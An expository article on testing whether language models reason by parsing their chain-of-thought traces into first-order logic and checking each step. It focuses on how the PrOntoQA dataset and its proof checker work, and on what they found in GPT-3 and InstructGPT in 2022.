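# Parsing chain-of-thought into symbolic proofs to test whether language models reason

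## What it means to check written reasoning as a proof

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question at once or first write out intermediate steps, which are called its chain-of-thought, or trace. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get the largest models of the time to write such steps, and that the models were more accurate when they did. In one problem, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer. When the example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

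A chain-of-thought trace resembles a proof, and since 2022 researchers have tested how close the resemblance is. They translate the steps into formal logic and use a program to check whether each one follows from what came before. They usually want to find out whether language models reason or only match patterns.

Wei and colleagues had already done a version of this by hand. They read 50 traces in which LaMDA 137B, a Google model, had correctly answered school maths problems. All but two traces were logically and mathematically correct, and those two reached the right answer by coincidence. They also warned that a trace only suggests how the model might have arrived at its answer, and they left fully explaining the underlying computation as an open question.

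### The logic a checker needs

Take three premises in words that mean nothing: every blarg is a zimon, every zimon is a glorp, and Rex is a blarg. In first-order logic, the usual language for such checks, "is a blarg" becomes a predicate, a symbol that stands for a property. An arrow stands for implication ("if … then"), and ∀x means "for all x". The premises become:

- ∀x (Blarg(x) → Zimon(x))
- ∀x (Zimon(x) → Glorp(x))
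- Blarg(rex)

The premise holds for all x, so it holds for Rex, which gives Blarg(rex) → Zimon(rex). Modus ponens lets us derive B from "if A then B" and A, so we can combine this with Blarg(rex) to get Zimon(rex). Applying the same two steps to the next premise gives Glorp(rex), which completes the proof.

Premises entail a conclusion if it must be true whenever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) states this in terms of interpretations, calling an argument valid if no interpretation of its symbols makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This definition doesn't depend on what a word like "blarg" means, so experimenters can fill a test with made-up words without changing its logic. A proof, by contrast, is a series of small steps that each apply a permitted rule. In classical first-order logic, an argument has a proof exactly when it is valid.

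Two proof checkers can disagree about the same step. Suppose a model writes "Rex is a glorp" straight after the three premises. The premises entail this, but deriving it takes more than one use of modus ponens. A checker that allows only one rule per step will reject it, while one that uses a solver such as Z3, which decides whether formulas entail one another, will accept it. Any figure for "valid steps" therefore means little unless we know which rules the checker allowed.

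A conclusion can also be true without being proved. "Some mammals lay eggs; the platypus is a mammal; so the platypus lays eggs" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Replacing "some" with "all" makes the argument valid but its first premise false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that a valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. A test that marks only final answers would give both arguments the same score, since they reach the same conclusion.

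### Two hypotheses and their predictions

The reasoning hypothesis is that a model reaches its answer through steps that would also work on new content. If it can get from "blarg" to "glorp", it can do the same with any other words in the same arrangement. The pattern-matching hypothesis is that the model recalls the answer or uses a shortcut, meaning a surface regularity that gives the right answer without the deduction. For example, it might answer "true" whenever the two names in the question appear close together in the premises.

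Replacing real words with made-up ones should lower a model's accuracy if it relies on matching patterns, since it has no text about those words to recall. The change shouldn't affect a model that reasons. A related test checks whether models follow logic or belief by using valid arguments with absurd conclusions and invalid arguments with plausible ones. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, some with real words and some with nonsense words. Twelve of the models did better when logic and common belief agreed, with an average effect of 10.8 percentage points. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and up to 46.9 for weaker ones, so a conclusion about language models in general is unlikely to hold.

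Sensitivity to content is an ambiguous sign, because people show it too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 models. In some, a painting or a city is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Both are still north of Ali after the turn, yet people were right 58% of the time about nearby things and 64% of the time about distant ones. The model that best fitted the human answers also did worse on the nearby items. When they disturbed groups of neurons inside models, they found that neurons sensitive to content did most to make the models' answers resemble human ones. They conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern-matching in both people and models. If so, the choice between the two hypotheses is badly posed, at least for everyday matters. But their scenarios depend on knowledge of the world, whereas a proof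 from stated premises does not, so changing the nouns in a proof should make no difference.

Longer proofs should also distinguish the hypotheses. Accuracy should drop sharply once proofs outgrow those in the training data if the model matches patterns, but decline more gradually with length if it reasons. Even a model that reasons will make some errors, and if it gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, it will finish 96% of two-step proofs but only 74% of fifteen-step proofs. One therefore has to look at how accuracy falls with length, not just whether it falls.

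That shape varies with the task. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), researchers trained models on statements of propositional logic with short proofs and tested them on statements that needed longer ones. Models that wrote reasoning traces did well when the family of statements was broad and the proofs were shallow, but did worse than models that wrote no trace when the family was narrow and the proofs were deep.

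Longer proofs also tend to come with longer prompts. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), which tests models in the logic programming language Prolog, found a correlation of 0.97 between proof length and prompt length, and a regression attributed failures mostly to prompt length. When the researchers varied proof depth at fixed prompt lengths, depth and prompt length lowered accuracy by comparable amounts. An experiment that only lengthens the proofs therefore cannot separate the effect of proof depth from that of prompt length.

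The third prediction is about what happens when someone edits the trace. Suppose they change "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 7" and make the model continue from there. If the answer comes from the written steps, it should change from 9 to 13, unless the model catches the error and corrects it. If the answer comes from recall or a shortcut, it should stay at 9. But a model that silently redid the subtraction would also answer 9, so an unchanged answer shows only that the model did not need the written step, not that it did not reason.

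### Memorization, comprehension and search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of two kinds of pattern-matching, memorization and comprehension. Memorization is near-exact retrieval of a token sequence the model has seen before, and it usually tolerates only small changes of wording. The paper's example is a multiple-choice question asking for the name of the fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", without having met the term. Comprehension is association between tokens that holds up under paraphrase. Asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" over "the desert" because it associates "populated" with "people".

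Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in the input and those in the output, by way of intermediate concepts. Starting from an input x, the system computes a state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until a state passes a test for having reached the goal. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on the states along the way, so a routine that always runs the same five steps does not qualify, even if its output is correct. They argue that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot do such open-ended search in a single forward pass (the run through the network that produces one token), because the depth of computation in a pass is fixed. Writing out steps gets around that limit, which is one reason the paper gives for evaluating the written steps. Its main reason is that the accuracy of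 final answers gives little help in diagnosing the process that produced them.

The same question can fall into different categories depending on the model's training data. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have to search for the solution to the fourth, but after seeing 10,000 it may complete the next by association. The categories are also hard to separate in practice. Nwadike and colleagues list ReClor, a set of reading questions about logical arguments, under both comprehension and reasoning.

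Their division is one of several proposals. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, reviews the definitions in use, argues that they do not fit how language models work, and would replace "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense. Højer treats a model as a mapping from a context to probabilities for the next token, and apparent logic as a kind of stability in that mapping. The probabilities barely change when someone rewrites the context in a way that preserves its logic, and they stay close to 1 for whatever a rule such as modus ponens permits. Swapping in made-up words is one way to measure that stability, but for Højer even an excellent score would show only that the mapping is stable. No experiment on traces could refute this position, because it concerns what "reasoning" should mean, whereas the reasoning and pattern-matching hypotheses predict different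 results.

### Translation, validity and dependence

Checking a trace as a proof raises three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The formal version must mean the same as the text for the check to apply to the model's reasoning. If a model writes "only blargs are zimons" and the translation is "every blarg is a zimon", the checker tests a step that the model never wrote.

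Checking written reasoning as a proof means testing whether each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. The result depends heavily on the method of counting. Nwadike and colleagues define a step validity rate, which averages the share of correct steps in each trace, and a verified solution rate, which counts only traces with no incorrect steps. If each of ten traces has ten steps and one error, the step validity rate is 90% and the verified solution rate is zero.

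*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two ways information can get from the prompt to the answer, either through the steps in the trace or directly. A trace is faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer, so a trace that the model bypassed is not faithful, no matter how good its logic is.

Validity and dependence can come apart in either direction:

| | The answer depends on the steps | The answer does not depend on the steps |
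|---|---|---|
| **Valid trace** | A model follows made-up names through a list of facts. Change one name in its trace and the answer changes to match. | A model solves a school maths problem correctly. Change a number in its working and it still gives the right answer. |
| **Invalid trace** | A model continues from a false step in a hard puzzle and ends with a wrong answer. | A model recalls that whales are mammals and writes "whales swim, so whales are mammals". |

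The whale example is invented, but the other three come from experiments. The one with made-up names comes from *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026). They altered the internal representation of a stated step in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 77% of cases the answer switched to the one the alteration implied.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a trace, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, 3.9% of continuations ended in a wrong answer on school maths problems, compared with 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The alterations were mostly changed numbers in the maths and false assertions in the puzzles, but a large gap remained when Jia and Mu used the same kind of alteration on different tasks. False assertions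 led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of the maths cases, and changed numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. So one model's answers can depend on its trace for some questions and not for others. Neither pair of researchers put the original traces through a formal checker. They kept those that ended in a right answer, and the "valid" row of the table assumes that, on such simple tasks, a right answer is a fair guide to whether the trace is valid.

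### Parsing the trace or parsing the question

Solvers are also used differently, in systems where the model translates the question into formulas and the solver works out the answer. A right answer from such a system is evidence that the model translated well, but not that it can carry out a deduction, because the solver did that part.

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, compared models that translate problems into logic for a solver with models that write their own traces. On PrOntoQA, a 2022 set of deduction questions, four commercial models from 2025 scored 100% either way. That score is label accuracy, the share of right final answers, and doesn't measure how many of the traces would pass as proofs. On problems of 14 to 17 steps, the models kept 62.2% of their accuracy on one-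 or two-step problems without a solver and 76.7% with one. The solver's logic stays sound at any depth, so Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to translation errors, such as failing to reuse a predicate consistently. They also note that a formula the solver accepts may not match the meaning of the original sentence.

Checking written reasoning as a proof requires parsing the sentences the model wrote on its way to the answer. In *VeriCoT* (2025), a language model turns each step into a first-order formula, a procedure known as autoformalization, and the solver Z3 then checks whether the premises and earlier steps entail it. Some steps have no adequate formula, and the system marks them as untranslatable. PrOntoQA's sentences are so regular that a semantic parser can turn each one into a formula using fixed rules, without a second model.

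## How PrOntoQA turns sentences into proof steps

A parser with fixed rules can read PrOntoQA's sentences because the same rules generated them. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) generated each question as logic and then turned it into English. They wanted to grade the chain of thought as well as the final answer, which they couldn't do automatically with questions about the real world, such as school maths problems. PrOntoQA is short for "Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering". An ontology here is a small hierarchy of concepts, some of which have properties.

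Each question has a context (a paragraph of rules), a query, a trace that proves the answer, and a label, "True" or "False". In the paper's running example, Fae is a cat, and the model has to decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The context contains seven rules, and the proof needs two of them.

### Building a question

The program first generates the hierarchy. Saparov and He kept it linear, with each concept directly above at most one other, so that the questions would not be too complex for the models of 2022. In Fae's case, the hierarchy runs from cat up through carnivore, mammal and vertebrate to animal. A concept can also have a property. For example, carnivores are not herbivorous, mammals are warm-blooded, and animals are multicellular. The program turns every link and every property into a formula, such as ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) or ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)),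 where ¬ means "not".

To generate a proof, the program picks a random starting concept on this line, assigns an individual to it with a formula such as cat(fae), and moves up one deduction at a time until the proof has the required length. The proof can end at a concept or a property.

Only two rules of deduction appear in these proofs. Ax, short for axiom, lets a proof state anything that the question supplies. The other rule, which the paper calls a hop, goes from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) to g(a). It rolls two small moves into one: applying the general rule to the individual, and then modus ponens. Fae's question takes two hops, and its gold proof has five lines:

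| Line | Formula | Sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat(fae) | Fae is a cat | Ax |
| 2 | ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) | Cats are carnivores | Ax |
| 3 | carnivore(fae) | Fae is a carnivore | hop from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) | Every carnivore is not herbivorous | Ax |
| 5 | ¬herbivorous(fae) | Fae is not herbivorous | hop from 3 and 4 |

Even when the concepts form a single line, the model has to choose which step to take. Once the trace has reached "Fae is a carnivore", one hop leads to "not herbivorous" and another leads to "mammal", and only the first answers the query. A model that takes the other hop can continue through valid steps (Fae is a vertebrate, Fae is an animal) without ever reaching the answer. *LAMBADA* (2022), which presents a method for proving statements backwards from the goal, used PrOntoQA partly because its questions test planning,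 since there are usually several paths to follow and only one leads to the proof.

A simple grammar then turns the formulas into sentences, with more than one possible wording for each. The link from cat to carnivore, for example, can become "Every cat is a carnivore" or "All cats are carnivores". Each line of the gold proof becomes one sentence of the gold trace. The query is either the proof's conclusion or its negation, with equal probability, so about half the labels are "True" and a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%.

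The program can list the rules in the context bottom-up or top-down. Bottom-up order matches the order in which the proof uses them, so a model can make some progress by copying them in sequence. Top-down order is the reverse, so the model has to go back through the paragraph to find each next rule.

### Invented names and false hierarchies

Anyone who knows about cats can answer Fae's question without reading the context, which makes it a weak test of deduction. PrOntoQA's standard questions therefore use made-up concepts with names like "wumpus", "jompus" and "numpus". Each question has a new hierarchy, so a wumpus may be an impus in one question and a numpus in the next, and memorizing what other questions state about wumpuses wouldn't help a model.

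Saparov and He made two more versions to measure how much real knowledge helps. For the "true" version, the program picks one of three ontologies they wrote by hand, which use real concepts in their real relations. For the "false" version, the program arranges real concept names at random, which is likely to produce statements such as "All mammals are cats".

All three versions can have the same number of hops and the same grammar. They differ in whether the model's knowledge agrees with the proof (true), contradicts it (false) or has no bearing on it (fictional). InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, did clearly better on true ontologies but still proved many conclusions about fictional things such as wumpuses, so its performance fell between what pure deduction and pure recall would produce.

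Invented names stop a model from recalling facts about the concepts, but the way the program builds its questions can introduce other patterns for the model to match.

### The distractor sentence

Saparov and He found one such regularity in their own data. When the context contained only the hierarchy, InstructGPT predicted the label almost perfectly, and it could do so without following the chain of concepts.

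In the talk *A systematic analysis of chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, the paper's second author, He (2022), gives an example that shows the shortcut. Alex is a jompus, and the query asks whether Alex is fruity. Jompuses are wumpuses, wumpuses are numpuses, and no numpus is fruity, so the answer is "False" after three hops. A model could skip these hops and search the context for the word "fruity". If the context contains only the hierarchy, the word occurs once, in "Every numpus is not fruity". That sentence contains "not", so the model answers "False", which is correct. This works every time because the program always puts the property from the query into exactly one sentence, and that sentence always applies to the individual.

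To fix this, the program invents a concept that has no link to the hierarchy and adds a sentence giving it the opposite property, at a random place in the context. In the Alex example, the added sentence is "Every impus is fruity". A search for "fruity" now finds one sentence supporting each answer, and the model has to work out which one applies to Alex.

The distractor can also lead a faulty trace to a wrong answer. In He's example trace, the model correctly derives "Alex is a numpus" but then writes "Every numpus is a dumpus", which is true in the context but useless for the proof. Next it writes "Dumpuses are impuses", which the context neither states nor implies. This step leads to the distractor, from which the model concludes that Alex is fruity.

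The questions still contain a subtler regularity. The distractor's concept appears in no other sentence, while the concept that settles the answer always appears elsewhere in the question. In Alex's context, one sentence mentions impuses and three mention numpuses. A model could therefore get every label right by checking which of the two concepts appears again, still without deducing anything. There is some evidence that at least one small model does not find this trick. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) made new PrOntoQA questions with the original distractor code and had Qwen3-1.7B answer them without a trace. It got 53.1% right, where guessing gives 50%. A stronger model might do better with the same trick, so it is worth grading the proof as well as the label, because the trick can't produce the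 proof steps.

### Parsing and proving each line

The prompt contains eight solved questions, each with its trace and label, followed by one for the model to solve. The model usually imitates the format, so most of what it writes stays within the grammar that produced the examples.

The checker turns each sentence back into a formula using a recursive descent parser, which has a small procedure for each pattern in the grammar. Each procedure calls others to read the parts of its pattern. In "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", the parser reads "every" as the start of a general rule, "carnivore" as the condition, and "not herbivorous" as a negated property. The result is ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)), which is the only reading the grammar permits.

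The checker then follows the paper's Algorithm 1. It goes through the model's trace line by line and keeps a list of what it has proved so far. It adds a line only if the line follows from the question's premises and the lines already on the list, so later lines cannot rely on one that failed. In Alex's case, "Dumpuses are impuses" is not added, so "Alex is an impus" and "Alex is fruity" fail as well. At the end, the checker checks whether the list contains the last line of the gold proof.

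To decide whether a line follows, the checker calls a function that works through these cases:

1. If the line is one of the premises, it is provable by Ax.
2. If the line is already on the list, there is nothing left to prove.
3. If the line is about an individual, the function finds a rule whose conclusion matches it and then calls itself to test whether the rule's condition is provable for that individual.
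4. If the line is a general rule, the function treats every rule in the context as an arrow from one concept to another and searches for a route along the arrows.
5. If none of this succeeds, the line is invalid.

Suppose the model writes "Fae is a mammal" right after "Fae is a cat". The line is neither a premise nor on the list. But the context has a rule that carnivores are mammals, so the function calls itself on "Fae is a carnivore". That isn't on the list either, but another rule is that cats are carnivores, so the function calls itself again on "Fae is a cat". This is a premise, so "Fae is a mammal" is provable, though the model left out several lines.

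### Fae's proof by hand

Saparov and He classify each step in three respects, because a proof can be hasty or aimless even when every line follows logically.

A step is strictly valid if it can be derived using only Ax and hops, the rules used in the gold proofs. It is broadly valid if deriving it requires another rule of logic, and invalid if it doesn't follow at all.

A step is atomic if it follows from the previous lines by exactly one application of a rule, and non-atomic if it requires more than one.

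The last criterion is utility, a term from He's slides. The paper calls a valid step misleading if it departs from the gold proof and does not help reach the goal, and correct otherwise. A step is canonical if it is strictly valid, atomic and correct, as all five lines of the gold proof are.

The table below applies these definitions to Fae's question. The first column lists the lines already in the trace that matter for the next line.

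| Already written | Next line | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 and 2 | Fae is a carnivore | canonical |
| Line 1 only | Fae is a carnivore | strictly valid and correct, but skips a line |
| Line 1 only | Every cat is not herbivorous | broadly valid and correct |
| Lines 1 to 3 | Every carnivore is a mammal | strictly valid but misleading |
| Lines 1 to 3 | Every carnivore is a cat | invalid |

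The same sentence, "Fae is a carnivore", appears in the first two rows with different verdicts. In the first row, the model has already written the rule that cats are carnivores, so the step takes a single hop. In the second row, the model hasn't written that rule, so the step takes two applications, Ax to bring in the rule and then the hop. People often leave out such rules in explanations, and the omission counts as a skip rather than an error under the paper's categories.

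"Every cat is not herbivorous" is a sound conclusion, since cats are carnivores and no carnivore is herbivorous. But no hop can produce it, because a hop always yields a claim about an individual. Deriving a general rule from two others requires the principle that if all f are g and all g are h, then all f are h, and no gold proof uses it. The sentence isn't in the gold proof either, but it helps to reach the goal because one hop from it gives "Fae is not herbivorous", so the paper lists it as correct.

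The step "Every carnivore is a mammal" is logically valid because the context states it, but it moves up the hierarchy and the answer is on a different branch. The paper's text gives the next line, "Fae is a mammal", as its example of a misleading step, while the slides mark the rule itself. In both cases, the trace diverges from the gold proof at the same point.

The invalid step reverses the rule that all cats are carnivores. It doesn't follow that all carnivores are cats, and no route along the arrows leads from carnivore to cat. In the paper's version of this trace, the model then writes "Fae is a cat", which the checker accepts because it is given in the question. A true line that seems to rest on a false one can still be valid if the premises support it independently.

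The printed pseudocode doesn't quite match these definitions, so anyone rebuilding the checker should work from the definitions. The pseudocode marks a line as misleading if all the premises it uses are in the gold proof and the line itself is not. It treats a premise as depending on itself, so "Every carnivore is a mammal" and the "Fae is a mammal" that follows it both fail the first condition and aren't marked as misleading. "Every cat is not herbivorous" meets both conditions and is marked, but the paper's table of examples classifies these cases the opposite way. The pseudocode also counts the same number of rule applications for "Fae is a carnivore" whether or not the model first wrote the rule about cats, so the count can't distinguish a canonical step from a skip. To match the table, a checker needs to track which premises the model has written, treat premises as depending on nothing,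 and test whether a derived rule brings the proof closer to its goal.

### When a proof counts as correct

With every step classified, one still has to decide which traces pass. Saparov and He count a proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, and they use four measures that differ in what is acceptable on that path:

- Strict proof accuracy allows only canonical steps.
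- "Skip" proof accuracy also allows strictly valid, correct steps that leave something out.
- Broad proof accuracy allows canonical steps and broadly valid ones.
- Valid proof accuracy allows any step that is strictly or broadly valid.

Applied to some possible traces for Fae's question, the definitions give these results:

| Trace | Strict | "Skip" | Broad | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gold proof | pass | pass | pass | pass |
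| The gold proof without "Cats are carnivores" | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| "Every cat is not herbivorous" in place of lines 2 to 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| The gold proof with a detour to "Fae is a mammal" | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The gold proof with "Every carnivore is a cat" added in the middle | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Lines 1 to 3, then "Fae is a mammal", then the label "True" | fail | fail | fail | fail |

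The fifth trace contains a logical error but passes even the strict measure, because the error isn't on the path to the conclusion. The strict measure limits the kinds of steps allowed on that path, but doesn't require the whole trace to be free of mistakes. The verified solution rate of Nwadike and colleagues would exclude this trace, because it counts only traces with no incorrect steps. The trace would also fail under the simpler description in He's slides, which presents the measures as conditions on every step. The paper's own definition is more generous, which matters when reading its figures.

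Lenient scoring can be defended because people who correct themselves halfway through a proof have still proved the result, and the checker never accepts a step that relies on an invalid one. But a model can also score well by writing down everything it can derive, since its output will then include the gold proof. Judging whether the model was working toward the conclusion requires looking at the types of steps it took as well as the pass rate.

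The last trace in the table has the right label but no proof, which label accuracy cannot detect. A model can also give a correct proof and the wrong label. The checker looks for the final line of the gold proof and ignores the label, so if a model proved "Fae is not herbivorous" and then wrote "False", its proof would still count as correct.

Sentences that the parser can't read count as wrong. If a model wrote "Being a cat, Fae must eat meat", most readers would accept it as a paraphrase of line 3, but it fits no pattern in the grammar. A low score can therefore come from bad logic or from wording the parser can't read. The eight solved questions in the prompt make the wording problem less likely, but they also mean that PrOntoQA tests whether models can reason in the style of those examples.

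### What the design gains and gives up

The main advantage of PrOntoQA's parsing is that a sentence that parses has exactly one meaning, so if the checker rejects it, the model being tested made the error. When a system like VeriCoT uses a language model to formalize ordinary prose, a failed check may instead come from a mistranslation.

Some of that certainty comes from a convention. In everyday English, "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" can mean either that no carnivore is herbivorous or only that not all of them are. PrOntoQA's grammar always uses the first meaning, so a model that used the second would fail the question even though its interpretation is valid English. The templates avoid the problems of ordinary language by excluding most of it.

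Knowing the correct proof in advance has been useful to other researchers too. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) corrupted chosen steps in correct PrOntoQA proofs to test a method for finding errors. Because the locations of the errors were known, every line could be labeled true or false. The paper also counts the fictional names and adjustable proof length as advantages of PrOntoQA.

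The tradeoff is that PrOntoQA covers only a very small part of logic. Every proof is a chain of hops, so the questions don't test whether a model can argue by cases, derive a contradiction or combine two conditions with "and". *LAMBADA* similarly compares it with ProofWriter, an earlier set of synthetic deduction questions that has more varied language and more kinds of rule. The checker is also narrower than the paper's definition of broadly valid steps, which are those provable in a stronger system, such as natural deduction. The only extra principle in the printed algorithm is the chaining of general rules. If a model wrote "Everything herbivorous is not a carnivore", which follows from line 4, the algorithm would find no route along the arrows and mark the step invalid.

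The proofs are also short, with at most five hops in the original experiments. This limit comes from the generator, not the method of checking. According to Huang and colleagues, the generator draws its hierarchies from only 17 concept names and can't go beyond four or five hops. They replaced the hierarchy code with code that builds a chain of exactly the required length, and enlarged the vocabulary to 624 names and 274 adjectives. The rest of the original code, including the grammar, parser and distractors, still worked on proofs of 64 hops. A separate solver confirmed the label and depth of every question.

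Another advantage of PrOntoQA is that each question has a unique proof, but this holds only under the rules it uses. With hops alone, the single line of concepts allows one proof from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is not herbivorous". If general rules can also be chained, there are two, and the second does not include the step "Fae is a carnivore". The number of proofs grows quickly with length. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) calculate that five implications in a row have one proof with modus ponens alone, but 42 with chaining. No step is common to all 42, although each proof needs every premise.

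This matters more in some datasets than in others. Juran and colleagues audited eight datasets, not including PrOntoQA, and counted the steps that every proof must include. ProofWriter questions with a stated depth of five had 4.74 such steps on average, while those in FLD×2, another synthetic set, had only about two. They also prove that adding rules can make a step avoidable but never necessary. A gold proof is therefore a fair standard only for a model that sticks to the generator's rules. The broadly valid category partly addresses this by recognizing one kind of alternative proof.

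Exploration is harder to allow for. Suppose a model reaches "Fae is a carnivore", tries "Fae is a mammal", sees that this leads nowhere and goes back. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search, which makes the detour part of the reasoning. PrOntoQA still accepts the proof if the model returns, but it classifies the detour as misleading whether the model took it deliberately or by mistake. Saparov and He acknowledge that people reasonably explore before they settle on a proof, and they suggest letting traces include such alternatives. But their gold traces contain only the direct route, as do the eight examples from which the model learns what a proof should look like.

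## What PrOntoQA found in GPT-3 and InstructGPT

In September 2022, Saparov and He ran PrOntoQA on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and on five versions of InstructGPT. They used 48 settings with 400 questions each, or 19,200 questions in total. Every prompt included the usual eight solved questions. The proofs took one, three or five hops, the rules came in top-down or bottom-up order, and the concepts were fictional, true or false. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. With 400 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

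Three of the InstructGPT models had 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The other two, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had 175 billion, as did GPT-3. Proof accuracy rose with size among the three smaller models, but only text-davinci-002 did better than chance, so the main results describe that model alone. Saparov and He suggest that this kind of reasoning may be an emergent ability, meaning one that appears only in large models. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other two models with 175 billion parameters did no better than chance. Saparov and He could not establish the cause, but they mention that text-davinci-002 could take in about twice as much text as text-davinci-001. He's slides also list training on human feedback and on code, with a question mark, as a possible reason.

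### Valid steps and wrong turns

The paper reports that on five-hop questions about fictional concepts, 93.2% of text-davinci-002's steps were strictly valid (derivable with Ax and hops alone), 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. The three categories are mutually exclusive, but the figures add up to 101.5%. He's slides also give 93.2% as the share of canonical steps, a narrower category. At least one of the numbers must be slightly wrong, but the discrepancy is too small to change the finding that most steps were logically sound.

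The gold proof for a five-hop question has eleven lines. If the 5.9% error rate applied independently to each line, about half of all traces would contain an invalid line, which could explain many failures without any fault in planning. To see which kind of error came first, Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. For text-davinci-002, it was usually a misleading step that was strictly valid and atomic, and far less often an invalid one. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first with an invalid step or a skipped line.

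Saparov and He compare proving to walking through a graph in which every edge is a valid step. The model's steps were almost always valid, but when it had several valid steps to choose from, it sometimes chose one that led away from the proof and didn't get back. They conclude that it was good at individual deductions but bad at planning a proof.

Their main example asks whether Alex, who is a zumpus, is hot. The rules put nine concepts in a line:

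jompus → rompus → zumpus → tumpus → wumpus → impus → dumpus → vumpus → numpus

Dumpuses are not hot, so the correct label is "False", after four hops up the line and one to the property. The distractor sentence is "Every yumpus is hot". The model wrote 21 lines and then a label:

| Lines | Content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | From "Alex is a zumpus" to "Alex is a dumpus" | Canonical, and identical in logic to the first nine lines of the gold proof |
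| 10 | "Dumpuses are vumpuses" | Valid but misleading; the proof needed "Every dumpus is not hot" |
| 11–13 | From "Alex is a vumpus" to "Alex is a numpus" | Valid, but now at the top of the line with nowhere to go |
| 14 | "Numpuses are jompuses" | Invalid; it joins the top of the line to the bottom |
| 15–19 | From "Alex is a jompus" back to "Alex is a zumpus" | The claims that Alex is a jompus and a rompus rest on line 14 and fail with it |
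| 20–21 | "Zumpuses are feisty. Alex is feisty" | Valid but irrelevant |
| Label | "True" | Wrong |

Only three of the 21 lines fail the check, so a trace can have 86% valid lines and still prove nothing about the question. The model took the wrong branch when it was two lines from finishing the proof. It made the invalid step four lines later, once it had run out of rules to apply.

This question demands less foresight than "planning" may suggest. At each concept, the model had a choice of two rules, one leading to a property and the other to the next concept. When it reached "dumpus", it only had to notice that one rule mentioned "hot", the word in the query. The eight solved examples also had five hops each, so counting would have helped. Still, the model wasn't choosing at random. A coin toss at each concept would give five correct choices in a row about 3% of the time, whereas text-davinci-002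 produced a valid proof for 54.5% of the five-hop fictional questions in top-down order.

In each example of failure in the paper and the slides, the model moves up to the next concept when it should move to the property. Moving up is also the most common step in the solved examples in the prompt, since it accounts for four of the five hops in a five-hop proof that ends in a property. The model may have planned badly, or it may have kept repeating that step. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

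In some correct proofs, the model took a misleading step, or in a few cases an invalid one, and then returned to the gold proof. The more steps it wrote away from the gold proof, the less likely it was to return. The first departure is therefore a good indication of where a failed proof went wrong, though the model might have failed even without it.

This planning limit was specific to the models of 2022. In 2026, AI systems produce proofs of major open problems in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

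### Real-world knowledge and sentence order

Text-davinci-002 did considerably better with true ontologies than with fictional or false ones. Its accuracy on true ontologies didn't fall when the proofs grew from three hops to five, which Saparov and He attribute to background knowledge that let the model skip hops. They think this reliance could be a problem in new situations, where the model lacks such knowledge.

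Some of the gap may also be due to there being only three true ontologies, which were used for both the test questions and the solved ones. If all three were equally likely, at least one solved question would share the test question's ontology 96% of the time. The model could then have taken some of the facts, or even whole lines of proof, from the prompt. It could not do this with fictional questions, because each had its own hierarchy.

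The false ontologies, which contradict real knowledge, are more informative about deduction. If text-davinci-002 had relied mainly on what it knew about mammals and cats, it should have done much worse on false ontologies than on fictional ones about wumpuses. It did only slightly worse, which suggests that it mostly followed the premises it was given.

Sentence order made little difference in short proofs, but its effect grew with the number of hops. Since the order of the premises doesn't change what they entail, this sensitivity shows that the model's success depended partly on how the text was laid out. The hardest combination was five hops in top-down order, the reverse of the gold proof's order. Saparov and He describe accuracy there as falling to chance, but the 50% chance rate applies only to the "True" or "False" label. In this setting 54.5% of the model's proofs were valid, which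 it couldn't have achieved by merely guessing the label.

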